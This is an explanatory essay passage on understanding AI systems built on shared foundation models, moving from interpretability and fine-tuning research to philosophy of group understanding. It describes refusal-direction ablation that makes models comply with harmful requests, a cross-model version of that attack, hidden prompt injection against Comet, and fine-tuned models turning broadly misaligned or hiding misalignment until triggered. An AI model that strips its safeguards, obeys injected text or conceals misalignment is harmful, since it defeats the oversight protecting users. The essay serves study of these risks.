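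XZ Utils is perhaps the best evidence for this view. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who had no role in the project, was measuring a database's performance when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to the compression library and found the back door before it reached most stable versions of Linux. Freund found it because he knew roughly how fast the whole system should be and looked for the part that was slowing it down, not because he had reviewed the package and worked out how it would affect the system.

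That is a limited but very useful kind of whole-system understanding, and the open code made it possible. The discovery also took luck, because a more efficient back door might not have caused a noticeable delay. Nobody knows how many other back doors have gone unnoticed. An employee who wondered about a strange €9,000 payment could investigate the same way and follow the claim through every one of the 400 packages, but would have to stop at the fraud scorer and write to the vendor.

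## Does understanding a few foundation models cover the systems built on them?

The insurer can't look inside the fraud vendor's scorer. But if the vendor built it on a well-known foundation model, researchers may already have studied much of what matters about it.

Understanding a few foundation models might cover the systems built on them, because thousands of companies build AI systems but most start from the same few models. Nobody can study thousands of systems in depth, but several research groups could study a few models in depth, and what they learned would apply wherever companies use those models. This argument depends on how concentrated the market is and how much of a derived system's behaviour comes from its foundation model.

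### Thirty agents and three families of models

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, provides the best evidence on concentration. It describes 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers chose them from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose agents that could do most of a task alone, that people could use without programming, and that had either a large following or a prominent developer. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, and a second person checked every entry. They did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four companies sent substantive comments.

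Nearly all the popular agents outside China rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, while Chinese developers run their own models. But each family contains many models, and nine of the 30 agents in the Index let customers choose between providers, so researchers would have to study more than three models. The Index also excludes specialised systems, such as an insurer's claims service.

Staufer and colleagues cautiously make the hopeful argument, noting that evaluators could focus on a handful of models. Their findings on disclosure show what this focus would leave out. They looked for public information on 30 agents in eight safety fields, such as guardrails, risk evaluations and outside testing, and found none for 135 of the 240 fields. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about third-party testing. Only four had a safety document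 about the agent itself.

The researchers recorded information about the agents, not what laboratories had published about the underlying models, so these gaps concern what the agents' developers added. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer criticizes many developers for treating safety information about the language model as sufficient. A company with a missing entry may have done testing and kept the results private. Either way, an outsider trying to understand one of these agents would probably learn much more about its model than about the rest of it.

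### Four sources of behaviour

A derived system's behaviour comes from its foundation model, any fine-tuning, its scaffold and its environment, which includes its users and the documents it reads. Knowing the foundation model helps with all four, but not equally:

| Source | Example from the claims service | What knowledge of the foundation model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | The payment agent can read a claim in Polish | Most of the explanation |
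| Fine-tuning | The document model leaves blurred amounts blank | What the model could do beforehand, and perhaps which changes come easily |
| Scaffold | The payment agent uses the typed figure if the invoice amount is zero | How reliably the model follows such a rule |
| Environment | A fraudster uploads a blurred invoice | How the model tends to respond to unclear images |

A researcher who completely understood the laboratory's model would have had no reason to expect the €9,000 payment, because the fine-tuning, an open-source package and the scaffold caused it.

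Real agents also differ in ways that their models don't explain. Staufer and colleagues report that ChatGPT Agent needed the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, whereas Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, continued without such approval once given a task. In 2025, security researchers also found that attackers could make Comet follow instructions by hiding them in a web page. Studying the model might explain why it confuses a page's text with its user's instructions, but the potential damage depends on which pages the agent reads and which accounts it can reach.

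Staufer and colleagues argue that safety-critical behaviour comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model. They don't measure how much each contributes, and a single percentage would mean little because the contributions of the model and the scaffold don't simply add up. For example, a rule in the scaffold only matters if the model follows it.

### Carrying a tool from one model to another

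The hopeful argument would be stronger if discoveries about one model applied to related models. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested this for three tools for reading or changing what happens inside a model.

One striking tool is the *refusal direction*. As a language model reads a request, it represents the text internally as a long list of numbers. Researchers average these lists over many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones to get the refusal direction. Adding it to the model's internal activity makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with many harmful ones.

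A direction from one model can't simply be copied into another, because their lists may have different lengths and the numbers stand for different things. Armstrong and colleagues therefore ran the same prompts through both models and fitted a linear map, a kind of translation that predicts the second model's numbers from the first's. The prompts needed no labels. They used 11 models from five families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (learned numbers), which gives 110 pairs of a source and a target. They then compared the carried tool with one built in the target itself:

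recovery = (effect of the carried tool − effect of no tool) ÷ (effect of the target's own tool − effect of no tool)

The map's training prompts made a large difference:

| Tool | Map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions | Map fitted on these plus task prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal steering | 54% | 102% |
| Choosing correct answers to school science questions | 16% | 88% |
| Choosing truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods | 77% | 98% |

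For refusal, the task prompts were 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests, but 16 of each worked equally well. Random directions recovered at most 1%. (The refusal averages cover 100 pairs, because one model refused too few harmful requests to serve as a target.)

Armstrong and colleagues explain these differences by *coverage*. A linear map learns to translate only the kinds of variation in its training prompts. Similarly, someone who learned to translate only from cookbooks would struggle with a contract, even if both languages had all the necessary words. A map fitted only on arithmetic word problems recovered 2% of refusal steering. Even training prompts on the right subject aren't always enough. The ordinary questions included 600 from the science test, but without candidate answers, and the tool for choosing answers takes a question and an answer together as input.

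They give each tool a coverage score, c, between 0 and 1, for how fully the map's training prompts cover it. If the two models correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, then, averaging out random noise:

sin(angle between the carried tool and the target's own) ≤ κ × √(1 − c²)

Here κ depends on the pair of models and is at least 1. Adding task prompts raised the score for refusal from 0.88 to 0.995, which reduces the largest possible angle from about 28 degrees to just under 6 if κ is exactly 1. The experiments fit this account fairly well. Refusal runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

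The most relevant result for derived systems comes from carrying tools between the instruction-trained models and four pre-trained models not yet trained to follow instructions. With task prompts, the tool for truthful answers and a third tool, which detects whether reviews are positive or negative, recovered 93–101%. The tool for science questions recovered 61–92%. So these tools can still work after a major kind of fine-tuning. The study didn't test them on a model fine-tuned for a narrow job such as reading invoices. Carrying a tool also requires access to the target model's internal activity, which a company renting a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

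### A tool is less than an explanation

Suppose a researcher transfers the refusal direction from the original model to the document model, which then starts refusing ordinary invoices. The researcher has learned that the document model contains something that plays the same role as the refusal direction does in the original. Armstrong and colleagues reasonably take such transfers as evidence that the models share a mechanism. But the experiment doesn't show what normally activates refusal in the document model, or whether fine-tuning made it refuse an invoice from a pharmacy. Someone who understood the model's refusals could at least make a good guess about whether it would refuse that invoice.

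Such an explanation would probably include a *circuit*, the set of components and connections inside a model that carries out a particular task. Researchers test a circuit by disrupting everything outside it and checking whether the model can still do the task.

Circuits carry over between models to some extent. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used the important components of a smaller model to predict which components would be important in a larger one. They went from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 3-billion-parameter one, and tested each of six tasks with a mapping learned from the other five. On a measure of how much of the model's behaviour the chosen components preserve, the predictions averaged 0.44, compared with 0.25 for random choices and 0.38 for a standard search of the larger model. Results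 were weaker for larger differences in size and much weaker for Qwen models. The method transfers a ranking of components, which helps researchers decide where to look, but they still have to work out what those components do.

Shao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning often strengthened a model's existing mechanisms and seldom replaced them. If that is generally true, an explanation of a foundation model should remain useful after fine-tuning.

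A more basic problem is that explanations may cover less of the original model than they seem to. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for circuits on slightly different versions of one task, changing, for example, the number of people in a sentence or the order of items in a list. In the May 2026 version of their results, the average overlap between circuits for variants of a task ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, which gives a lower figure than people might expect. Two circuits of 1,000 connections each would share about 460 at an overlap of 0.30 and about 800 at 0.66.

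Different connections could still do the same job, so Rai and colleagues also tested each circuit on the other variants. In one task, a model reads which object is in which box and then answers a question about one of them. A circuit found using questions about the second object in the list reproduced 111% of the full model's performance on such questions, but only 33% on questions about the eighth. (A circuit can exceed 100% if the rest of the model lowers performance.) Complete failures were rarer, with neither circuit working on the other variant in seven of the 136 pairs they later analyzed.

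They also mixed arithmetic questions with questions about boxes. The circuits found separately for each task hardly worked on the other task's questions. But a search on an equal mixture returned a single circuit that preserved 90% of performance on arithmetic and 85% on boxes. This circuit passed the usual test even though it combined two mechanisms, which a researcher could easily have described as one.

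These experiments varied the questions and kept the model the same, so they don't show that fine-tuning destroys circuits. But derived systems usually differ from the original in their inputs as well as their model. An explanation of how the laboratory's model finds the total on a three-line invoice might fail on a thirty-line one even before the document company does any training.

### When narrow training has broad effects

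Fine-tuning can also change much more than a developer intended. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. As expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans, in answers to questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning roughly harmful or hostile to human interests, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

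Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. So the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter, not only its content. Someone who had studied GPT-4o's coding and its ethics separately would have had little reason to predict this link.

Later work suggests the effect is less universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They point out that the original team chose the questions behind the 20% figure for their interesting answers. They add that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was very sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data.

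Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide the broadest recent comparison, with eight open models each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and excluded questions from the subject of the training data. Their measure compares the rise in a behaviour with how far it could have risen:

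susceptibility = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60% would score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The Ministral model had also become less capable, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The fine-tuning method did not modify an important part of most of the Qwen model's layers, which might explain why the model hardly changed.

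Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size, which seems to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein. The datasets may partly explain the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein mainly used insecure code, while Domingues and colleagues also used other kinds of harmful or incorrect answers. On insecure code, their eight models, none larger than 70 billion parameters, had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original questions. Discrimination still rose by 0.18 on the new measure, so the original questions did not detect a change. Even when two fine-tuned models had identical rates on the original questions, their scores for at least one of the eight behaviours typically differed by 0.28.

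Most companies don't deliberately train on bad answers. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with good answers, susceptibility to emergent misalignment was near zero. The document company trains on correctly read invoices, so its risk is probably low. But Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5% in some models, so the risk isn't zero.

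Whether prevention works also seems to depend on the model. Betley and colleagues doubted that stopping training early would help, based on experiments with one 32-billion-parameter model. Schreiber and Goldstein found that early stopping avoided the problem in five of seven affected runs, while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. But according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common interventions can hide the behaviour until a particular context triggers it, so a model that passes the usual tests may not be fixed.

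Knowledge of the original model does help explain what happens. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work that found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters. Strengthening this feature made a model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise argues that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. If so, researchers can learn from a foundation model what kinds of character it could adopt, even if they can't tell which one a customer's data will bring out. However, *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited support for stable internal signs of misalignment.

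In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimated the original model's contribution. They recorded its internal activity as it read each test question, before the narrow fine-tuning, and used this to predict how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers would be. The predictions accounted for 20–50% of the variation between questions. But the researchers needed the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions to learn how to predict the others, so the document company couldn't have made these predictions before training.

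### Comparing the model before and after

If researchers understand the foundation model well, they might not need to study a fine-tuned version from scratch. They could look for what has changed, an approach known as *model diffing*.

One method needs only the two models' predictions. A language model scores every possible next word or piece of a word. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs both models on the same texts, subtracts the original model's scores from the fine-tuned model's, and combines the differences across many texts into a ranked list of words. For the document model, the list might include "total", "VAT" and "illegible". A reader could guess from this list that the company had trained the model on invoices and taught it something about unreadable ones, but would have to test the model to learn how it handles them.

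Other methods compare internal activity. A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary of features for the original and fine-tuned models, so researchers can see which features fine-tuning changed. Earlier versions struggled when the fine-tuning was narrow, because most features stay the same. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) designed a version that prioritises differing features. They tested it on 10 models with 1–9 billion parameters that researchers had deliberately altered, for example by teaching them false facts or making them misaligned. They found features that caused the new behaviour.

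Researchers may not always need to look inside models to find how they behave differently. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares a method based on internal features with one in which a language model describes the behavioural differences in plain words. The two performed about equally well, and the plain descriptions were usually more abstract. A description such as "It leaves out amounts it can't read" would be more useful to the insurer than a list of features. The advantage of internal features is that researchers can strengthen or weaken them to check whether they cause the behaviour.

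All these methods describe how a model differs from the original, so they explain little to someone who doesn't understand the original. They also require access to both models. An outsider often can't tell which model to compare with, since only about a quarter of the models on Hugging Face have a usable record of their parent. Comparing the two models also would not reveal the payment agent's rule about typed figures, because that rule is in the scaffold.

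### One flaw in many systems

Suppose 100 insurers each rely on a model that has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. If they all use different models and the flaws are independent, about one insurer is affected on average, and the chance that ten or more are affected is less than one in a million. If they all use the same model, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 are affected.

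Knowledge of a model is much more useful when many systems share it, because one research team can find a flaw on behalf of all 100 insurers. A missed flaw also does much more damage. In the University of Cambridge's statement, Staufer says that a price change, an outage or a decline in safety could spread from one model to hundreds of agents, but that the shared dependence also creates opportunities for evaluation and monitoring. These effects are inferred from which models the agents use, and the Index doesn't measure how often agents built on one model fail together.

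Finding the flaw in a foundation model doesn't fix it in every system built on that model. The laboratory can update a model it runs itself, but a company that has fine-tuned its own copy will still have the flaw until it fixes that copy, even if the law requires the laboratory to report the flaw to the company. Some systems may be unaffected, because fine-tuning removed the flaw or the scaffold never triggers it. So each insurer still has to test its own service, although it now knows what to test for.

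Attackers can benefit from shared structure too. When Armstrong and colleagues suppressed refusals using a refusal direction carried over from another model, an automated safety checker marked 33–54% of the target models' answers to harmful requests as unsafe, compared with 6–8% normally. The attack worked even between model families. But it requires access to the target's internals, and anyone with that access could find the target's own refusal direction directly.

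Some hidden traits spread only between related models. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model, another copy of the original model, on those numbers. The student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another test, training on insecure code had made the teacher misaligned. Students trained on its numbers gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

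Traits passed from teacher to student only when both started from the same model or from closely matched ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed traits to each other, probably because they share a starting point, but unrelated models generally did not. A record of both models' origins would have revealed the risk, even though inspecting the training data would not have. Cloud and colleagues therefore suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and their training data come from.

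If the fraud scorer started from the laboratory model and learned from that model's labels, it could have picked up traits that nobody can see in the labels. The experiments mainly used numbers, code and written reasoning, so it is unclear how much of a trait could pass through simple labels of "fraud" or "not fraud".

Ordinary mistakes in the labels are a more obvious danger, because they could cause the document model and the fraud scorer to miss the same forgeries. Suppose each misses 5% of forged invoices. If their errors are independent, both miss one forgery in 400, but if their errors coincide, both could miss as many as one in 20. The insurer could measure the overlap without knowing anything about the foundation model, by running a few thousand known forgeries through both components and counting how many both miss, but it would first have to suspect that the two might fail together.

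## Can a group understand what none of its members understands?

The specialists who know the parts of the claims service work for different organisations, and studying a shared foundation model won't bring them together. But perhaps no single person needs to understand the service if they can understand it as a group. Much of the debate about whether groups can do this stems from a study of sailors.

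### Fixing a ship's position

In 1984 Edwin Hutchins, a civilian scientist at a US Navy laboratory, began studying navigation teams at work on Navy ships. At sea, one person usually navigates alone. Near a port, where the ship has little room to manoeuvre, the work can be too much for one person and a team takes over. Charles Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describes how a team of up to ten people finds the ship's position, usually every three minutes:

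1. Two observers, one on each side of the ship, aim sights at three landmarks and read off each one's *bearing*, its compass direction from the ship.
2. They report the bearings over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. A plotter uses a tool like a protractor to draw each bearing as a line on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross.
4. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the navigator and an assistant supervise.

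An observer only has to read a three-digit number at the right moment. The plotter turns that number back into a direction without seeing the landmark, and the chart contains the work of surveyors who may have died long ago. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, therefore treats the team and its instruments as one system that computes the ship's position. This is the standard example of *distributed cognition*, in which people and tools each do part of the thinking. Hutchins argues that the way a group is organised can give it cognitive properties that nobody could predict from the properties of its members.

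According to Bazerman, no one on the navigation team is aware of everything going on at any moment. But the navigator understands navigation, having an overview of the whole process and being able to do most of it alone, though more slowly. So the case is good evidence that a group can compute something no member computes, but much weaker evidence that it can understand something no member understands.

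### How the team catches its mistakes

Navigation teams made a surprising number of errors, but Seifert and Hutchins report in *Learning from Error* that the teams caught nearly all of them. One reason is that they took a third bearing. Two bearing lines are enough to give a position, and the third is a check on the other two. The three lines normally form a small triangle, and a wrong bearing makes it larger. If a landmark is two nautical miles away, misreading its bearing by three degrees moves the line by about 190 metres.

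Another reason is that sailors learn the jobs in the same order that the data passes through them. Novices start by taking bearings and later move on to plotting them, so a plotter who receives a strange number knows from experience how an observer might have produced it. In one case, a novice had to work out how far west the ship could continue at noon and still be back in harbour by 4 p.m. He marked a point four hours' sailing from the harbour, forgetting that the ship also needed time to get there. A more experienced sailor who was watching saw the mistake at once.

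Some ships also have an *evaluator*, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and only watches for errors. The drawback is that the evaluator could otherwise share the work, and the others might then make fewer mistakes.

The claims service has no equivalent of these arrangements. Nobody follows a claim from one supplier's component to the next. The service had two figures for the same claim, €0 and €9,000, but nobody had put them on the same chart.

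### Knowing who knows what

If members of a group know different things, they also need to know whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this arrangement *transactive memory*. In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, the philosopher Ludwig describes a group assembling a radio. Each member remembers some of the steps and knows who remembers the rest and when to ask them. There is evidence that groups that train together do better than groups put together at random from people who have each trained for part of the task.

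The insurer could build a simple transactive memory by listing a contact for every component. Its engineers would then know whom to call about an odd fraud score. Transactive memory helps people find an answer once they have a question, but nobody had a reason to ask the package's maintainer about blank numbers, so the list would not have prevented the €9,000 payment.

### Is it enough if most members understand?

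The simplest account of group understanding, which Boyd calls *deflationary*, is that a group understands something if all or most of its members do. On this account, the people behind the claims service don't understand it as a group, since hardly any of them understand it individually.

Boyd finds two problems with the account. The first is that members may understand the same event through different explanations. Suppose one historian thinks Rome fell because of barbarian invasions and another thinks it fell because of corruption. If either would have been enough to bring Rome down, both historians partly understand why it fell. But each rejects the other's explanation, so they can't give a consistent answer as a group.

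The second problem is how to add up the members' beliefs. Suppose three of the insurer's engineers investigate the €9,000 payment and reach these conclusions:

| Engineer | A package turned the blank into a zero | The agent used the typed figure | Both together caused the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If they vote on each reason separately, both reasons pass two to one, so the group seems to have the correct explanation. If they vote on the full explanation, it fails two to one. Boyd considers both procedures plausible and doesn't claim the problem is insoluble. In practice, the insurer should probably worry less about the voting rule than about whether A and B will listen to C.

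### When the group's view is better than its members' views

On an *inflationary* account, a group's understanding doesn't depend only on whether its members understand. In *Understanding phenomena*, Malfatti (2022) argues that a group can understand something that none of its members understands.

Malfatti holds that understanding something means reasonably endorsing a theory, model or other aid that is intelligible and gives accurate information about it. Endorsing a theory means relying on it as a good guide to reality, not just going along with it temporarily. Malfatti imagines a school where all the science teachers privately deny that people are causing climate change. The principal asks them to run an information desk on the subject. They study the science carefully and agree that, as a group, they should follow the scientific community. At the desk, they use the scientific community's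 theory to answer students' questions. Malfatti argues that the individual teachers don't understand climate change because they don't endorse the theory, but that the group does understand it because the group endorses the theory.

This clever example doesn't help much with the claims service. As Malfatti acknowledges in a note, every teacher can explain the theory and draw conclusions from it. The group adds only the endorsement. The insurer has the opposite problem. Its staff would endorse a correct account of the service, but no one can give them one they can follow. Malfatti replies that understanding may be collective if there is even one condition for it that only the group meets, and that one could construct a case in which the group can also do things its members can't.

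Delarivière argues in *Collective Understanding* (2020) that people judge whether someone understands geometry by what that person can do with it, because nobody can look into another person's mind. Memorising a few answers isn't enough, since memorised answers don't help when the questions change. Delarivière concludes that understanding something means having enough of the relevant abilities, and that a group could in principle have them.

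But whose abilities are they? Delarivière compares three groups taking the same exam:

- In the Composite Class, people take turns adding their own answers. Some answers are expert and others are wrong, and there is no point in treating the result as the work of one mind.
- In the Summative Class, the group gives whichever answer most members agree on. Its answers are consistent, but "the class thinks" is only shorthand for "most members think".
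- On the Expert Planet, every inhabitant plays the part of one neuron in an expert's brain, and the planet fills in an enormous exam paper. Its inhabitants may know nothing about the subject.

Delarivière attributes understanding to the planet because it can do everything the expert can, and because there is no simple way to translate the planet's beliefs into those of its inhabitants. Without such a translation, talking about what the group believes is more than shorthand for talking about what its members believe. An average doesn't meet this second condition, because it follows in an obvious way from the members' beliefs. For example, if one person thinks that 3 + 2 is 4 and another thinks it is 6, their average is the correct answer, 5, even though neither of them believes it.

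An insurer that answers every question about its service by forwarding it to a supplier is a Composite Class. If it always asks the same brilliant engineer, "the insurer understands" is shorthand for "the engineer understands". Delarivière leaves open whether any real group understands in more than this shorthand sense. Being like the planet also has a drawback, because the harder it is to trace a group's answers back to its members, the harder it is for any member to notice a wrong answer.

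### The problem of distributed grasping

Boyd favours an inflationary account but sees a serious difficulty with it. A group can easily spread facts and reasons across its members. Suppose Ana knows that the package turns blanks into zeros, and Ben knows that the payment agent replaces zeros with the typed figure. Between them, they have both reasons. But grasping means seeing how the reasons fit together, and neither of them sees that, so it is hard to say where in the group the grasping could be. Boyd calls this the *problem of distributed grasping*.

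Boyd's solution begins with grasping in the physical sense. A man falls into a fast river and a friend throws him a rope. The current is too strong for one person, so three others take hold as well, and together they pull him out. None of them could have held on to the rope alone, but the group had a firm grasp of it. Boyd proposes that a group grasps why something is so if:

1. the fact and the reasons for it are represented somewhere in the group;
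2. the members rely on one another, in that they recognise both that they are contributing to a shared goal of understanding it and that they couldn't reach this goal alone.

The reliance has to be mutual. If the first friend is a bodybuilder who could manage by himself, and the others only pretend to pull, the grasp is his alone. Likewise, if one student does all the work on a group project, only that student understands the result. The members of a large laboratory needn't all rely on one another directly, as long as they rely on others in their own team and the teams rely on each other.

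One objection is that a group may produce understanding without having it, as when several experts explain something to a person who then understands it. Boyd replies that in a good car repair shop, nobody ends up understanding how to fix the whole car, and that since the understanding must belong to something, it belongs to the shop. But this assumes that there is a single understanding of the whole car. A sceptic could say that there are only the mechanics' partial understandings, which their cooperation makes very useful.

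The definition also seems too weak. Four people pulling a rope in the same direction pull harder than one, even if they never speak, because forces add up on their own. Reasons don't combine in this way. Suppose the insurer brings its four specialists together to find out how the service handles unreadable invoices. They all know that they are working towards this goal and that they need each other, and between them they know all four rules. They meet both of Boyd's conditions before anyone speaks, but they can't explain or predict the €9,000 payment until they have put the rules together.

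Boyd's mechanics do communicate, so an obvious fix is to amend the definition to require that the group communicates and can connect its reasons when someone asks. This makes the account much more plausible, but once the specialists have connected the four rules, at least one of them will probably see how the rules lead to the payment, and then the grasping is no longer distributed.

A group is more likely to have an ability its members lack when it must answer many different questions. No mechanic can explain every fault in a car, but a good shop can explain almost any fault a customer brings in, even if each explanation is understood by at least one mechanic. Boyd's solution works reasonably well for this broad ability, but it is less convincing as an account of how a group could grasp a single explanation that no member grasps.

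### Many contributors or a group mind?

Ludwig thinks that arguments for group minds often rest on a misunderstanding of ordinary sentences. "We lifted the piano" means that the piano went up and each of us helped raise it, not that a further being made up of all of us lifted it. Ludwig analyses "We solved the crossword" in the same way. It means that several people contributed to one result, which can be true even if none of them could have achieved it alone.

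Ludwig criticizes arguments of roughly this form: a group solved a problem, a person who solved it would have been thinking, so the group was thinking. He points out that the same reasoning would show that a group that lifts a piano is a single agent. A further counterexample is three people who work on one problem in turn, each devoting a lifetime to it and building on the previous person's work. Together they solve it, but the three were never all alive at the same time, so it is hard to believe that a group mind solved it.

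Defenders of group minds also appeal to a principle of parity. If a process would count as thinking inside one head, they argue, it should count as thinking when a group does it. Ludwig asks what makes it the same process. If it only has to turn the same inputs into the same outputs, the principle is false, because whether something is thinking also depends on the steps in between. If those steps have to match too, imagining them inside a head doesn't help, because we would still need an independent reason to call them thinking.

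Ludwig allows that a group could in principle have a mind, and denies only that these examples show one. The argument is about thinking and memory, but it carries over to understanding fairly easily. Once the four specialists have explained the €9,000 payment, we can describe everything that happened by saying what each of them knew and told the others, without treating the group as a fifth thinker.

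Delarivière could answer that such a description is sometimes too complicated to be useful, and that we should then treat the group as an agent. But Delarivière sees no difference between a real agent and something we can usefully treat as one, while Ludwig insists on that difference. The insurer could not settle this disagreement by discovering more about its service. *Do Scientific Communities Understand?* defends a third option, fictionalism, an attempt to make sense of talk about what a scientific field understands without claiming that the field itself literally understands anything.

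They can all agree that groups do things their members couldn't do alone. That collective ability may be all the insurer needs to predict failures and repair the service. But if a customer or a court wants someone to justify a decision, it matters whether any person can do so.

### Results that nobody can answer for

Scientists often rely on results that they can't check. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper on the lifetime of certain particles. It had 99 authors, and many of them wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number, so they had to trust one another. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no individual does. He left both options open, but suggested that the second may be easier to accept, because it keeps the idea that whoever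 knows something must have the evidence for it.

In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig added that such trust is only as good as the people who receive it, who must be honest, competent and careful, and must know the limits of their own knowledge. The last requirement is particularly difficult for suppliers of AI components to meet. The fraud vendor may have the first three qualities and still not know that its scorer treats a missing amount as a very small one.

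*Making an Author in Radically Collaborative Research* (2017), by Bryce Huebner, Quill Kukla and Eric Winsberg, considers projects in which researchers from many fields and places work together without anyone who can oversee all their methods. Each team makes judgement calls that often depend on which mistakes it considers worse. For example, clinics in a drug trial may have to decide whether a patient's headache counts as a side effect. A clinic that counts every headache may make a safe drug look dangerous, and one that counts hardly any may make a dangerous drug look safe. If the clinics judge differently, the final figure reflects a mixture of policies that nobody chose. Huebner and colleagues therefore doubt that such a project has an author in the usual sense of someone who can answer for the whole result.

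The makers of the claims service made similar judgements. The document company thought a blank was safer than a wrong guess. The insurer's engineers presumably let the payment agent use the typed figure so that honest customers wouldn't have to wait. Both choices are sensible, but nobody decided that the insurer should pay unverified amounts of up to €9,000, so nobody could defend it as a policy.

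### A proof that could be lost with its experts

The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in mathematics, is an unusually clear case of collective work that may outlast anyone's understanding of it. A *finite group*, in the mathematical sense, describes a limited set of symmetries, such as the ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. *Simple* groups can't be broken down into smaller groups, so their role is roughly that of prime numbers in arithmetic. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

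About a hundred mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s, in several hundred articles with more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who had done much to coordinate the work, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete. But one part, on quasithin groups, relied on a long manuscript that its author had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a new proof of about 1,200 pages.

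For about twenty years, the community believed it had a complete proof when it did not. Specialists knew about the gap, but a mathematician who only used the theorem could easily have missed it. People found and repaired the gap because a few experts still knew the whole argument well enough to see what was missing.

Those experts were getting older, and few young mathematicians wanted to spend years learning the proof of a theorem that had already been proved. Some feared that once the experts had died, nobody would be able to find their way through the articles, even though the articles would still be available. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had begun a second, unified version of the proof in the 1980s. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. Ten volumes had appeared by 2023, but the series was still unfinished.

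The mathematicians had advantages that the insurer lacks. They worked in one field, published their reasoning and studied something that never changes. Even so, the articles alone didn't preserve the understanding, which also depended on people who knew how the articles fitted together. The second version is largely an attempt to write that knowledge down.

### What a group needs in order to understand

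The convincing examples of group understanding depend on members having roles that are stable enough for others to rely on, although the roles can change in an emergency. In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) describes a ship that lost an important navigational instrument while entering a harbour. After a rather chaotic search, the team settled into a new division of labour that worked well. Hutchins argues that much of it came from individuals adapting to what was in front of them, and that it was in place before any of them recognised it as a solution. But the sailors were on one ship and shared one urgent goal, whereas the insurer's suppliers may not even know when another supplier has updated its model.

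Members also have to communicate, but Hutchins found in computer simulations of groups that more communication isn't always better. Ludwig describes an experiment in which people in a network each had to choose a colour different from their neighbours' colours. They solved the problem faster when they could see only their immediate neighbours. The insurer needs its suppliers to report things that affect what other components do, such as blank amounts, but they don't need to report everything.

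Trust is more complicated. It is justified when people have a good chance of finding out that it was misplaced. In Boyd's bad repair shop, mechanics constantly recheck one another's work because they don't trust each other, and Boyd counts this against the shop. But on a ship, constant checking is part of what makes the team reliable. The difference may be that the sailors' checks are routine and informative, while the mechanics' checks only repeat work.

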